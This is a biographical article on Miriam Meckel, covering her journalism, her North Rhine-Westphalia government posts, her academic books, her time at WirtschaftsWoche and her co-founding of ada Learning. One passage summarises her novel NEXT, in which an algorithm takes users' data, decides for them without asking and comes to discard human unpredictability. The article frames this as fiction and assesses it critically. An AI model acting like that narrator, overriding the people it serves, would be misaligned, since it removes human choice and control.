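# Miriam Meckel's career in journalism, state government, academia and AI education

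## Television, a Münster professorship and state government, 1990 to 2005

Miriam Meckel (born 18 July 1967 in Hilden, near Düsseldorf) is a German communication scholar and journalist who has also worked in state government and co-founded an education company. She is a full professor at the University of St. Gallen in Switzerland and, according to Villa Aurora & Thomas Mann House's *Miriam Meckel*, holds a fellowship from that cultural institution from September to December 2026. Her main posts are these:

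- from 1990: television presenter, reporter and editor at WDR, Vox and RTL
- 1999–2001: professor of communication studies at the University of Münster
- 2001–2002: spokesperson for the government of North Rhine-Westphalia
- 2002–2005: state secretary for Europe, international affairs and media in the same government
- since 2005: professor in St. Gallen, at first for corporate communication (how organisations communicate with staff, customers, media and the public)
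- 2014–2017: editor-in-chief of the business weekly WirtschaftsWoche
- from 2017: publisher of WirtschaftsWoche, a senior role that does not include running the newsroom
- 2020: co-founder of the education company ada Learning

### Studies, television and the early books

Meckel studied communication science, sinology, political science and law in Münster and Taipei, according to a biography (*Professor Miriam Meckel*) from SIAF, a Zurich institute that runs public lectures. She earned a doctorate at Münster in 1995. The communication institute there is one of the oldest in Germany, and the journal *medien & zeit* devoted a 2019 issue to its centenary.

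According to a career summary in the advertising trade publication W&V, *Miriam Meckel wird Chefredakteurin der "Wirtschaftswoche"*, Meckel began her career in 1990 as a presenter, reporter and editor on television news and magazine programmes at WDR, Vox and RTL. WDR is the public broadcaster for North Rhine-Westphalia and belongs to the national ARD network, which drew most of its income from a compulsory licence fee. Vox and RTL are commercial channels funded by advertising. Meckel had therefore worked in both public and commercial broadcasting before she helped regulate them.

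Premium Speakers, an agency that books her for lectures, says she worked in journalism for ten years after finishing her studies. But she started in 1990 and took up the Münster chair only nine years later, in 1999, and she also earned her doctorate and published several books in that time. Her television work and research must have overlapped for much of the decade.

Meckel's books from this period are closely related to her work. *Fernsehen ohne Grenzen?* (1994) takes its title from "Television without Frontiers", the 1989 European directive that allowed a channel licensed in one member state to broadcast into all the others. Meckel added a question mark and a subtitle that contrasts integration, in which open borders would produce something like a common European television, with segmentation, in which they would produce a collection of separate audiences. A general introduction to international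 communication followed in 1996. *Fernsehnachrichten* (1998) covers the structures, functions and processes of television news. *Redaktionsmanagement* (1999) draws on theory and practice to discuss how to manage a newsroom, which Meckel did not do herself until fifteen years later.

Meckel's subjects widened around the turn of the century. In 1999 she published a book with Klaus Kamps, Patrick Rössler and Werner Gephart on how the media staged the celebrity and fate of Diana Spencer. She published *Cyberworlds* (2000), on the computer worlds of the future, with Marianne Ravenstein, a Münster colleague. *Die globale @genda* (2001) dealt with communication and globalisation.

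### The chair in Münster

In 1999 the University of Münster appointed Meckel professor of communication studies, and she took over running the institute. The University of St.Gallen, her later employer, gives her title there as managing director in its profile *Miriam Meckel*. At German universities this is usually an administrative job that professors hold for a limited term, so it implies less seniority than the English title suggests.

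Speaker biographies describe her as the youngest professor of the day, but they disagree on the details. *Miriam Meckel*, a profile from the digital-marketing event company OMR, describes her as the youngest in Germany, at 31. Premium Speakers gives her age as 32 and ties the record to the Münster chair. Either age is possible for a 1999 appointment, because Meckel turned 32 on 18 July that year. Showing that she was the youngest in Germany would require a comparison across every discipline, which neither biography offers. She did hold a chair at an age when many German academics were still working towards the qualification for one.

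She did not hold the post for long. By 23 May 2001 the university newspaper, muz (2001), was referring to Siegfried J. Schmidt as director of the institute. The same issue announced the annual conference of Germany's communication scholars, which the institute was hosting that week. The closing panel, on the internet and globalisation, was to include Wolfgang Clement, head of the state government and Meckel's employer from that spring.

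### How the state government works, and when Meckel joined it

Germany is a federation of sixteen states, each with its own parliament and government. In North Rhine-Westphalia, the most populous, the parliament (the Landtag) elects a minister-president, who heads the government and appoints the ministers. Each minister has a state secretary, who is the highest official in the ministry. The minister-president's office, the State Chancellery, also has state secretaries. State secretaries are officials and don't need a seat in parliament, but their posts depend on political confidence, and the government can retire them at any time.

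The Chancellery coordinates the ministries and handles some policy directly. In Land NRW's current organisation plan, media policy has its own unit there, and European and international affairs have a division under a minister with a state secretary. Media policy matters at this level because in Germany the states, not the federal government, make broadcasting law.

Biographies agree that Meckel became government spokesperson in 2001, which W&V narrows to spring, but they differ on when she took the post for Europe, international affairs and media. The University of St.Gallen gives 2002, while W&V reports that Peer Steinbrück appointed her just under two years after spring 2001, which points to around the start of 2003. Wolfgang Clement was minister-president from 1998 to 2002 and then federal minister for economics and labour, according to Kloepfel Consulting's *Profile of Dr. h. c. Wolfgang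 Clement*. The Landtag elected Steinbrück to succeed him on 6 November 2002, and by the end of that year the parliament's magazine, Landtag intern (2002), was referring to Steinbrück, until then finance minister, as minister-president. An appointment in the last weeks of 2002 fits all these dates, and an earlier one does not.

### Spokesperson for Clement

A government spokesperson speaks to the press for the whole government rather than for a party. Meckel spoke for the governments of Clement and Steinbrück, both Social Democrats (SPD), whose party governed with the Greens. The journalist Pascal Beucker noted in 2003 that the SPD had been in power in the state since 1966. Steinbrück seemed at the time to be considering the liberal FDP as a new partner, but the FDP remained in opposition throughout Meckel's time in government.

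Clement knew the work from experience, having been a political editor and deputy chief editor at a Dortmund newspaper, spokesman for the SPD's national executive from 1981 to 1986, and then chief editor of the Hamburger Morgenpost. Meckel had worked in television and held a chair in communication, and she joined his office with the rank of state secretary.

There is little public record of what she did in the job, as is usual for spokespeople, who speak in the government's name. In November 2001 she won the Cicero prize, a German award for public speaking. The University of St.Gallen lists the category as science, so the jury was presumably honouring her more as a professor than as a spokesperson. In 2005 the Berlin daily taz counted her among the country's few glamorous political officials and judged that nobody else in the Düsseldorf government represented the state's media industry so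 well. Premium Speakers, a lecture agency with a reason to select praise, reprints the passage, but it is a newspaper's judgement from the time and concerns her media portfolio, for which there is better evidence.

Armin Laschet, minister-president from 2017 to 2021, later gave Meckel the state's Order of Merit at a ceremony for ten recipients. He was a Christian Democrat (CDU), a political opponent of the government in which she had served. The order recognises service to the state in any field, so the award was not specifically for her years in government.

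### State secretary for Europe

The fullest record of Meckel's state government post is her speech *Abschlussstatement zum „Europaforum NRW“* (Meckel, 2003). She gave it on 28 November 2003 to close a conference in Düsseldorf on how well the state could make itself heard in the European Union. A minister, Wolfram Kuschke, had opened the day. Meckel mostly spoke as "we", meaning the state government, so the speech is better evidence of the policy she represented than of what she devised herself.

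Part of it concerned the draft European constitution, then in the last phase of negotiation. The German states feared that the EU would legislate on matters they could handle themselves, which the principle of subsidiarity is meant to prevent. The draft gave them an "early-warning system". The European Commission would have to justify each proposal on subsidiarity grounds and send it to the national parliaments, where each chamber would have six weeks to object. If a third of the parliaments objected (a quarter in some cases), the Commission would have to review the proposal, but it could still keep, change or withdraw it. The states would act through the Bundesrat, the federal chamber in which their governments sit, which could also sue at the European Court of Justice once a law had passed.

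Meckel welcomed the early-warning mechanism but spent most of her time on how easily the states could waste it. Six weeks was short, she argued, so officials had to know what the Commission was planning before it published a proposal. One region could not reach the threshold alone and would need allies in other member states, but it should avoid doing other people's work for them. She wanted the states to make a small number of well-argued complaints, because nobody would listen if they objected too often. French and Dutch voters rejected the constitution in referendums in 2005, but the Lisbon Treaty kept the early-warning system and extended the period to eight weeks.

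German states cannot represent the country abroad, and their offices in Brussels are in effect lobbying posts. Meckel also said in the speech that Brussels had 3,800 lobby offices with some 40,000 staff, including about 200 regional offices, and that she expected the competition to grow when ten countries joined the European Union in May 2004. The state government had considered moving its own office into a larger building with the state's business associations, but decided to rebuild on the existing site.

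Her best example of early influence was REACH, the system the Commission was preparing for the registration, evaluation and authorisation of chemicals. North Rhine-Westphalia had a large chemical industry. After a draft appeared in May 2003, Steinbrück invited the industry and others to a meeting in the Landtag, which the environment commissioner, Margot Wallström, attended. The state government submitted the results to the Commission's online consultation, then set up a simulation to test key parts of the system in practice, with results due at the end of the year. Meckel said the state supported the aims of REACH but wanted rules that companies could work with, and that protecting people and the environment had to be balanced against the industry's competitiveness.

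### The licence-fee dispute

The biggest media-policy fight of these years was over funding for public broadcasting. Households with a radio or television set paid a monthly fee, €16.15 in 2003. The procedure for setting it goes back to a 1994 Federal Constitutional Court ruling meant to keep politicians from using the fee to reward or punish broadcasters. The broadcasters report how much money they need, an independent commission (the KEF) examines the figures and recommends an amount, and the states put that amount into a treaty that all sixteen state parliaments must ratify.

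Matzen (2004) reports in *Chronik der Medienentwicklung in Deutschland 2003* that the public networks ARD and ZDF asked for about €1.90 more a month for 2005 to 2008. The KEF allowed them €1.07 in its draft of October 2003 and €1.09 in its final report of January 2004.

On 4 June 2003, without waiting for the KEF, Steinbrück published six theses on the broadcasting system, including a two-year moratorium that would have delayed any fee increase until 2007. Jobst Plog, the chairman of ARD, replied with six antitheses. In November Steinbrück went further in a joint paper with two conservative state premiers, Edmund Stoiber of Bavaria and Georg Milbradt of Saxony. It called for drastic savings in public broadcasting and no increase in 2005. The broadcasters, the unions, the Greens and Steinbrück's own party rejected the paper, while some CDU and FDP politicians and the commercial channels supported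 it.

After nearly two years of argument, the heads of government agreed on 88 cents from April 2005, 21 cents less than the KEF had recommended.

The broadcasters said regional self-interest explained why Stoiber and Steinbrück went to such trouble for so little. The two men governed the states where the two big commercial television groups had their headquarters, and a poorer ARD and ZDF would help both groups. In *Für ein paar Cent weniger*, Meier (2005), who worked for a member of the KEF but was writing in a personal capacity, gives a more structural explanation. He argues that the court had let the broadcasters help define their own task and had then obliged the states to pay for it. ARD and ZDF also compete with each other, so neither can risk asking for less than the other, and both ask for a lot. A state that objects needs the agreement of the other fifteen. The only step it can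 take alone is to cancel a broadcasting treaty, which could end the nationwide fee and probably the national programmes too, and no government wants to be responsible for that.

If Meier is right, the motives of individual politicians matter less than the broadcasters suggested, because any government that wanted to slow the growth of public broadcasting would have fought over the fee. Meier also thought that the states had taken large legal risks for a small saving, and in September 2007 the Constitutional Court held that the cut had violated the freedom of broadcasting.

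Meckel was the state secretary for media when both papers appeared. She probably played some part in them, but Matzen attributes the June paper to Steinbrück and the November paper to the three heads of government, and there is no good basis for attributing any of the theses to her. Her role in a smaller media decision is also unclear. In September 2003 the government announced that it would close NRW Medien GmbH, a company with a budget of €11.2 million that ran the state's annual media congress and tried to attract multimedia firms. The government planned to do the company's policy work itself or pass it to existing bodies.

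SIAF's biography describes Meckel's time in politics as a detour of one legislative period. It ended with the state election of 22 May 2005, when the CDU under Jürgen Rüttgers won and gained a majority together with the FDP after 39 years of SPD government. Steinbrück, under whom Meckel had served as a state secretary, lost office. She took up the chair in St. Gallen the same year.

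## The St. Gallen professorship and the books on digital life

### The chair and its institute

Meckel's new subject was close to her last job, because a spokesperson does for a cabinet much of what a communication department does for a company's board. St. Gallen, which specialises in business and economics, trains people for such departments. Her chair belongs to its Institute for Media and Communications Management (MCM-HSG), which studies media companies as well as corporate communication.

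Meckel's profile page at the University of St.Gallen lists her research fields as communication and media management and international communication. Corporate communication, the subject in her job title, appears only under "further fields", along with media economics. Judging by this list, her research at St. Gallen continued the subjects of her books from the 1990s.

Meckel ran an institute at St. Gallen from 2005, according to Université de Neuchâtel's *Meckel Miriam*, which calls her "a director", perhaps because she shared the post. The job was partly a business one, since St. Gallen's institutes raise part of their own budgets through executive courses and commissioned research. The Neuchâtel page also wrongly introduces her as a former spokesperson for the FDP, since the party was in opposition at the time. But SXSW's *Miriam Meckel* supports its account of her institute role, listing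 her as managing director before she joined WirtschaftsWoche. Speakers at the Austin festival supply biographies of this kind themselves. Neither biography names a project or decision of hers as director.

The page on Meckel's 2026 fellowship from Villa Aurora & Thomas Mann House lists her as a full professor specialising in communication management and technologies, so she still holds a full professorship despite the unpaid leave she took to run WirtschaftsWoche. The university's two online profiles of her are identical except for their headings, "Full Professor of Corporate Communication" and "Member". Both career summaries stop in 2005, so neither is good evidence of her current position. "Member" probably means that she belongs to the institute and is not a rank.

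Outside the university, Meckel advised clients on strategic communication and wrote for the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung, the Neue Zürcher Zeitung, Bloomberg's opinion pages and her own blog. She sat on the boards of Message, a journal about journalism, and of a Munich institute that trains young journalists. As a juror for the Development Gateway Foundation at the World Bank, she helped set up its Petersberg Prize.

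### Visiting posts, fellowships and a talk show

In 2006 and 2007 Meckel returned to television with a monthly political talk show, whose title the SXSW biography translates as "Miriam Meckel – Viewpoints". She was also a visiting professor in Neuchâtel and at Singapore Management University, and for several years a faculty associate of Harvard's Berkman Center for Internet & Society. Faculty associates take part in the center's research community while keeping their jobs elsewhere.

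In 2008 Meckel received an Eisenhower Fellowship, which brings mid-career professionals to the United States for several weeks of meetings in their field. She also received a John F. Kennedy Memorial Fellowship, which is for German scholars at Harvard's Center for European Studies. Villa Aurora & Thomas Mann House dates it to 2016, when she was still editor-in-chief of WirtschaftsWoche. She was in Boston in April 2017, the month she moved from editor to publisher, so she may have spent part of the fellowship there that spring.

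### Being unreachable

Meckel's first book for a general audience from these years, *Das Glück der Unerreichbarkeit* (2007), came out in the year of the first iPhone, when constant availability still mostly meant mobile calls, text messages and e-mail. The title translates as "The happiness of being unreachable", though *Glück* can also mean luck. Meckel argues that time out of reach is good in itself and that people have to secure it deliberately. The subtitle refers to ways out of the "communication trap".

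Research from the same period helps explain why constant reachability can be a trap even though every phone has an off switch. *Kommunikative Erreichbarkeit*, a Vienna master's thesis (Eissner-Eissenstein, 2009), collected work on how people live with phones, e-mail and chat. In one 2008 survey of 1,100 Austrians, 89% wanted to be able to reach family, partners and friends at any time, but only 78% wanted to be reachable at any time themselves. The communication scholar Joachim Höflich called this wish to reach others without always being within reach a syndrome. The sociologist Günter Burkart had observed that people now had to justify being unreachable. Anyone who switches off alone therefore has to explain why and risks offending friends, while everybody else's expectations stay the same.

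This limits what advice to individuals can do. A reader who follows the book may well be happier, but the pressure comes from other people's habits, which one person can't change by switching off. The media psychologist Markus Appel, whom Eissner-Eissenstein cites, was more optimistic about the new media at the time. He thought that chatting and blogging improved verbal skills and that young people were reading and writing much more than before.

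Eissner-Eissenstein, surveying a field that had mostly studied the mobile phone, credits Meckel with raising the problem of reachability. She dates the book to 2008, which is probably the date of a later edition. This single sentence in a student's thesis shows that the book had entered the academic discussion, but not that it had much influence there.

### The burnout book

*Brief an mein Leben* ("Letter to my life", 2010), which Meckel wrote during a stay in a clinic, describes her own experience of the same overload. Ten years earlier, in *Michael Bodin*, Meckel (2000) had reviewed Bodin's book on the causes of burnout among journalists and the ways out of it.

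In the new book she looked for the causes of overwork largely in her own inner conflicts and fears, which had made her ask too much of herself. A short reader's note on niepelt.ch, *Miriam Meckel’s “Brief an mein Leben (Letter to my Life)”*, also mentions her thoughts on prejudice, the role of workers and handwritten letters. Handwritten letters fit the 2007 argument because they take time to write and nobody expects a reply within the hour.

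The book came out as burnout was becoming a regular cover story in German magazines, and sociologists soon took an interest in it. *Leistung und Erschöpfung* (Neckel and Wagner, 2013) introduces a collection of essays in which Monica Titton compares Meckel with Ralf Rangnick, a football coach who had also spoken publicly about his burnout. Rangnick blamed his diet and insisted that the problem had affected his body, not his mind. Titton finds Meckel's account very different because it is literary and deals openly with psychological conflict. But in Neckel and Wagner's summary, burnout became in both cases a stage in a life story that was meant to lead to a better use of one's own resources.

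That criticism is serious because a demanding employer also wants people to make better use of their resources. Neckel and Wagner trace the idea of burnout to the New York psychoanalyst Herbert Freudenberger, who described it in 1974 among people working with drug addicts. He thought people burned out by straining to meet unrealistic expectations, which could be their own or society's. Neckel and Wagner think society has become a larger source of these expectations. They point to fixed-term contracts, competition inside firms and the demand that employees identify completely with their work. Advice on looking after oneself then treats a social problem as a personal weakness. They quote a comparison of such advice to telling asbestos factory workers to dust more carefully at home.

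The comparison is aimed at all burnout advice literature and only partly fits Meckel's book. A professor has more control over her working day than most employees, so self-imposed demands may explain her case well, but they are a much worse explanation for somebody whose contract ends in six months. The book's weakness as an argument about work is that it starts from an untypical job.

A writer in the left-wing journal Emanzipation (2012) objected instead to who gets to speak. The writer argued that the book had earned Meckel prestige, or "symbolic capital", as well as sales. A few people who come across well on talk shows were speaking about themselves, supposedly on behalf of many others, while works councils kept reporting that both employees and employers treated psychological strain as taboo. Dahl's theatre magazine article *Ausser das Theater brennt* (2015) gives this some support.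 It told the stories of three anonymous theatre workers with burnout. Dahl allowed that people already in the public eye, such as Meckel and the television chef Tim Mälzer, may have benefited from publishing their experience. This is a reason not to treat Meckel as a representative of others with burnout, but it doesn't count against what she wrote.

The television film *Brief an mein Leben* (Egger, 2015) is a loose adaptation of the book. The director Urs Egger and the screenwriter Laila Stieler turned the main character into Toni, a professor of oceanography, played by Marie Bäumer. Toni demands a quick cure from her doctor, and her insistence on efficiency makes matters worse. The film comes close to Titton's criticism because it treats the wish to get back to full performance as part of the problem. Bavaria Fernsehproduktion shot it in the autumn of 2014 for the public broadcaster ZDF,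 and it premiered at the Munich film festival on 26 June 2015. Biographies of Meckel usually date the film to 2016, the year it was broadcast on television and Bäumer won the prize for best actress at the FIPA festival in Biarritz.

### A future without humans

Meckel had previously written about people who wear themselves out with their devices. *NEXT* (2011), subtitled "memories of a future without us", is about what the devices learn while people use them. Its narrators are an algorithm and the last human being. The bookseller Schweitzer Online lists a 320-page paperback edition from January 2013.

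*NEXT* (Meckel, 2013) opens with an algorithm narrating, looking back on its victory and addressing a human "you". It began as a tool that solved small problems. Then people gave it access to all their personal data, and it could order what they needed without asking. Once it could calculate its users, it came to see them as the only source of uncertainty in the system. The algorithms kept the parts of people that fitted their processes and discarded the rest, including indecision, ambivalence and unguided feeling. A few "digital refusers" held out for a while.

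The algorithm briefly considers whether people gave up on purpose because they knew they could not keep up, but rejects the idea. People still thought of algorithms as tools that carried out human decisions, so they did not realise that the matter concerned their own existence. The algorithm adds that its programmers had never taught it to recognise its limits. The book's real argument is that the harm comes from the habit of handing over small decisions one after another, none of which looks important enough to refuse.

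One chapter of *NEXT* connects the story to Meckel's 2007 book, which recommended being unreachable for the sake of one's happiness. The algorithm remembers hours or even days when its user didn't need it and the flow of data stopped. The user sat in an armchair with a stack of paper, doing something he called reading, and nothing could distract him. This unreachable time was the last in which a person could not be predicted, and the algorithms decided that they had to take possession of it.

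The book is harder to assess as a forecast. According to the publisher's text for *Next* on jpc, twenty data points are enough to calculate a human being, and the computer knows our decisions before we do, as with recommendations from Amazon, Apple and Facebook. But a shop can sell more books with recommendations that are only somewhat better than chance, without being close to knowing what a person will decide. The story makes the larger claim plausible by giving the algorithm wishes, a taste for power and a faction, the "determinists". No recommendation system in 2011 had any of these. The warning about delegation, which is the more persuasive half of the book, doesn't depend on them.

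In 2013 Meckel published *Wir verschwinden* ("We are disappearing"), a much shorter book on human beings in the digital age. Its title continues the theme of *NEXT*, but in the present tense.

### Brain-hacking and the right to one's own mind

*Mein Kopf gehört mir* ("My head belongs to me", 2018) opens with an experiment Meckel did on herself in Boston in April 2017. She tried an app-controlled device that sends a weak current into the head through two electrodes and is supposed to make the user more alert or more relaxed. She vomited several times and could not eat or sleep for the next 36 hours. One trial on one person, with no comparison, is little evidence of how risky such devices are. Meckel uses the episode mainly as an image of self-improvement turning into self-harm.

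She argues that people who measure their steps and sleep with fitness bracelets soon want better numbers, and that they now want to improve their brains in the same way. She discusses doing this with drugs such as Ritalin and modafinil, electrical stimulation, and interfaces that connect the brain directly to a computer. If these methods work, a person's chances in life may come to depend on mental performance that money can buy. She calls this "neurocapitalism" and imagines a brain-data cloud subscription for €299 a month and a new underclass of people who cannot pay.

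The title adapts "Mein Bauch gehört mir" ("my belly belongs to me"), a slogan of the German campaign for abortion rights in the 1970s. Meckel takes from it a demand for self-determination, which means that people should be free to alter their brains or to leave them as they are. She expects the freedom to refuse to be harder to keep. In her view, technologies that make life easier tend to win, and once enough people have adopted them, those who refuse get left behind. She thus takes up a problem that the book on availability had left open, which is that one person's refusal achieves little when everyone else has accepted. She calls for a public debate about what to protect, and one chapter treats mental self-determination as a human right.

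The other part of Meckel's case concerns privacy. She notes that people could already play computer games, write texts and move a robotic arm with their thoughts, and concludes that the brain will become an open book as the technology develops. She asks who would own the copyright in a thought that a machine had read out, and whether thoughts would need a data protection law. Her conclusion is a large step from the systems of that time, which mostly decoded movements that a user was trying to make and required the user's cooperation. Meckel writes that she is no neuroscientist and that the researchers she interviewed know far more about the brain than she ever will, but she doesn't want to leave the decision to them. She also dismisses the popular claim that people use only ten per cent of their brains.

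New Books in German's *Own Your Mind* (2018) recommended the book warmly. It contrasted Meckel with the American technology writer Kevin Kelly, whose *The Inevitable* (2016) advises readers to embrace coming changes, including constant tracking. New Books in German promotes German books for translation, so praise was to be expected, and two details in the recommendation are inaccurate. It describes the Boston test as an experiment "involving thirty-six hours without sleep", but the sleeplessness was an effect of the device. It also reports that Meckel finds the idea of a performance-enhancing brain chip abhorrent. Her introduction takes a more liberal position, that anyone who wants to extend or change their mind with drugs, electric current or a computer link may do so, provided that nobody else makes the decision for them.

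## Running WirtschaftsWoche and founding ada

### The appointment

In autumn 2014 Meckel became editor-in-chief of WirtschaftsWoche ("business week"), a German weekly for managers and others with a professional interest in the economy. The magazine dates from 1926 and has its newsroom in Düsseldorf, where Meckel had worked for the state government. Its publisher, a media group then controlled by Dieter von Holtzbrinck, also publishes the business daily Handelsblatt.

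Meckel replaced Roland Tichy, who had been editor-in-chief since 2007, on 1 October. Tichy became a managing director of Holtzbrinck's venture-capital company and was to keep writing for the group's titles. In a statement quoted by W&V, Holtzbrinck praised Tichy for extending the magazine's lead over its competitors and for commentaries that defended the market economy. He said Meckel would bring business knowledge and political experience, and that she knew how the next generation of decision-makers thought and used the media. The statement suggests that Holtzbrinck was looking for younger readers.

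She was the first woman in the post, according to *Returning to her roots in journalism* (2014), a notice on Germany's official information portal. The list of editors in Surf Wiki, an online encyclopedia, supports this for the period it covers, which goes back to 1971.

The University of St. Gallen gave her unpaid leave until 31 December 2017 and planned to hire a replacement for three years. She could therefore try the job without giving up her professorship, but she would have to choose between them, or find a way to combine them, by the time her leave ended.

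### One newsroom for print and online

WirtschaftsWoche had separate teams for the magazine and the website when Meckel arrived, and she set out to merge them. W&V's *"Wirtschaftswoche" sieht im Netz rot und baut um* outlines the plan, citing the trade newsletter Kontakter. All 90 journalists would work for every platform, coordinated by three duty editors, who organise a newsroom's daily production. One of the three, Daniel Rettig, came from the online team.

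W&V pointed out that Wolfgang Büchner had just failed to do the same at the news magazine Der Spiegel. The comparison makes Meckel's task look harder than it was. Der Spiegel's print staff owned just over half of the company, so an editor needed their support to change how they worked, while WirtschaftsWoche's journalists had no such power.

The website's finances gave the publisher a reason to want the merger. Traffic had grown strongly, but advertising did not bring in enough money. The trade newsletter Kontakter put the site's annual revenue at about €3 million and its loss at about €1 million, which people at the publishing house considered much too high. These figures do not come from published accounts.

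A merger can reduce such a loss by having the magazine's existing reporters also write for the website. But the publisher then has to decide how to split their salaries between the magazine and the site, and a different split changes the site's reported loss without saving any money. Even a much better result in later years would not prove that the merger had worked.

### What the circulation figures show

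Meckel inherited a magazine with falling sales. In the first quarter of 2014 it sold about 153,000 copies an issue, some 40,000 fewer than a decade earlier, according to IVW, which audits circulation in Germany. Iconic International, a media sales agency, has published a figure for 2015. iq media, which sells the magazine's advertising space, has published more recent ones in a presentation (2024) and in its *Anzeigenpreisliste 2026 Nr.1* (2026).

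| Period | Circulation | Editor-in-chief | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2005 | 183,156 | Stefan Baron | Surf Wiki |
| 2010 | 182,603 | Roland Tichy | Surf Wiki |
| Second half of 2013 | 155,085 | Roland Tichy | Surf Wiki |
| First quarter of 2014 | about 153,000 | Roland Tichy | W&V |
| 2015 | 137,291 | Miriam Meckel | Iconic International |
| Fourth quarter of 2023 | 86,278 | Horst von Buttlar | iq media |
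| Second quarter of 2025 | 90,733 | Horst von Buttlar | iq media |

Circulation fell by about a tenth between early 2014 and 2015, and Tichy was still editor for the first months of that period. It had hardly changed between 2005 and 2010 but then dropped by 15% in about three years, so the decline was well under way before Meckel arrived. It also continued for years after she left the newsroom. The table covers only part of her time as editor because it has no figure for 2016 or early 2017.

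Other German weeklies were losing readers at a similar rate. In one quarter of the mid-2010s, Stern sold 7% fewer copies than a year before and Focus 8% fewer, according to W&V's *E-Paper rettet "Spiegel"-Auflage*. Stern and Focus are general-interest magazines, though, and a business title could do better. Handelsblatt, from the same publisher as WirtschaftsWoche, increased its sales to 125,860 copies by the end of 2017, according to Advance's *IQ's portfolio sees impressive circulation rise despite market trend* (2018). Advance was promoting the titles that iq media sells, but the figure comes from IVW.

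An editor does not control everything in these totals. According to iq media, 80% of WirtschaftsWoche's circulation in 2024 was "hard", which in the German trade means regular subscriptions and single copies. The rest typically consists of discounted and bulk copies, such as those for airlines, which a publisher can increase or cut without changing the magazine's content. The totals also include electronic copies, which were one reason Der Spiegel held up better than Stern and Focus.

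The magazine also earns money from advertising. In 2024 an issue cost €7.50 and a full-page advertisement had a list price of €36,100, so one page sold at full price was worth as much as about 4,800 copies. Advertisers mainly want to reach people who decide how companies spend money. A survey of these decision-makers estimated that 351,000 of them read the magazine in 2015 and 283,000 in 2025, a drop of about a fifth. The number of copies sold fell by about a third over the same period.

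The figures show that Meckel had not stopped the decline by 2015. Determining whether she slowed it or made it worse would require a good estimate of what the magazine would have sold under someone else, which the figures can't provide.

### From editor-in-chief to publisher

On 19 December 2016, WirtschaftsWoche announced that Meckel would become publisher and Beat Balzli would replace her as editor-in-chief. The change took effect in April 2017, when she had held that job for two and a half years and had nine months left of her leave from St. Gallen.

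The Ad Club's *Dr. Miriam Meckel*, a speaker biography from shortly before the change, lists her planned work as publisher: the magazine's digitalisation, membership community and international expansion. This work was closer to business development than to journalism.

The best-documented product of this period is a new website, which launched in February 2018. *The All-new WirtschaftsWoche.de* (2018), by Edenspiekermann, the design agency that worked on the site, describes how the team held workshops on what readers wanted at different times of day and developed new formats to match. Meckel, as publisher, praised the site as faster and better structured. But Balzli and Lutz Knappmann, who ran the website, were also closely involved, and it is unclear how much of the work was hers.

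Meckel also belonged to the media group's wider management team. When the group enlarged that team, W&V's *Handelsblatt mit neuer Führungsriege* listed her as an existing member alongside Balzli and Sven Afhüppe of Handelsblatt. The seven new members each had a business function such as finance, technology or sales. The group described the three journalists as sources of ideas and strong voices of the newsrooms, so their role seems to have been to advise rather than run a department.

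Biographies disagree about when Meckel stopped being publisher. OMR's profile gives 2017, which is too early because she still had the title when the new website appeared in February 2018. Tech Europe's *Prof. Dr. Miriam Meckel* says she was editor-in-chief and publisher from 2014 to 2019. The later date is probably right because it fits the other evidence, but it comes from a promotional biography, not an announcement by the publishing company.

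### How ada began

While she was publisher of WirtschaftsWoche, Meckel started a second project inside the media group. She named it ada after Ada Lovelace, the nineteenth-century English mathematician often described as the first programmer. It opened in June 2018 with the Morals & Machines conference, where the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, spoke to a robot. A newsletter and a podcast followed, then a quarterly print magazine about digital life.

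According to Edenspiekermann's *ada Magazine*, the agency also worked with Meckel's team to make a trial version of the magazine and test it on readers, and the team then developed the first issue on its own. The magazine was to carry reports, interviews, portraits and essays. At this stage ada was mostly a journalism project that also included a conference.

The education business soon followed. Schnetgöke writes in *Innovative and inspiring training*, a post on Deutsche Telekom's blog, that the company's employees have been able to take ada's one-year training programme alongside their jobs since 2019. ada Learning's *Growth needs strong Roots* also gives 2019 as ada's founding year. ada Learning's press release *Morals & Machines* (2023) dates the company itself to 2019, but ada Learning GmbH, the limited company that now runs the programme, dates from 2020, after the programme had started.

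Meckel founded the company ada with Léa Steinacker, Verena Pausder and the Handelsblatt Media Group. Steinacker, a social scientist, later wrote a book about artificial intelligence with Meckel. Pausder, an entrepreneur, had worked on digital education for children.

### What ada teaches

ada's main product is the fellowship, the one-year programme that Telekom's employees take. Despite the name it is not a grant. Employers choose members of staff and pay for them to take part.

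ada Learning's *One Year of Growth within the ada Fellowship* describes the curriculum. Participants do not have to learn programming, but they should come to understand algorithms, AI and data well enough to use them at work. Other parts cover leadership, innovation, organisational culture and how to cope with change. There are more than fifteen online modules, in German and English. A module on sustainability, for example, takes four hours and uses cases from companies trying to become climate neutral. ada made it with several of its clients, including the engineering companies Bosch and Trumpf.

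Participants also attend lectures, local meetings and co-working days. In the programme's Future Lab, they pick a problem from their own organisation and use AI tools to work on it in teams of four to six people from different organisations. One project produced SmartQuote, a program that suggests product specifications based on information from the customer. Participants from the bank HypoVereinsbank made a tool for assessing leadership in teams.

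There are no exams or homework, and everyone who finishes gets a certificate, which ada calls proof of a "comprehensive understanding of digital transformation and innovation". Without a test, the certificate shows only that someone took part. The projects are better evidence that participants learned something useful, although a team can build a good tool without every member understanding how it works.

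ada counts more than 2,000 fellows from over 70 organisations, or roughly 30 for each organisation. They include the consumer-goods company Henkel as well as Telekom and Trumpf. Handelsblatt has sent employees too, so one of ada's clients belongs to the group that co-founded it. For the benefits, ada relies on praise from clients and participants. Managers who chose the programme have some reason to speak well of it, and satisfied participants can't show whether their companies work better as a result.

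ada also sells a shorter online course on AI literacy, for which the European Union created much of the demand. Article 4 of the EU's AI Act, which began to apply in February 2025, required companies that develop or use AI to make sure their staff knew enough about it. ada Learning's *Boost Your Employees' AI Literacy* sets out the content. Employees learn how the Act defines an AI system, how high-risk systems differ from others and which role their own company has under the law. They then look at cases from other companies, and receive templates and a handbook. The article did not prescribe a particular course, so employers could also meet the requirement with training of their own.

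### How ada earns its money

According to the company's standard contract terms, which ada Learning (2026) updated in July 2026, most clients are organisations that buy programmes for their employees, though individuals can buy them too. Each order sets the price, and ada sends the invoice as soon as the contract is signed. A client has to pay even if it nominates participants too late or they fail to turn up. Under ada's terms for its online platform, a client buys a quota of places and gives them to its staff.

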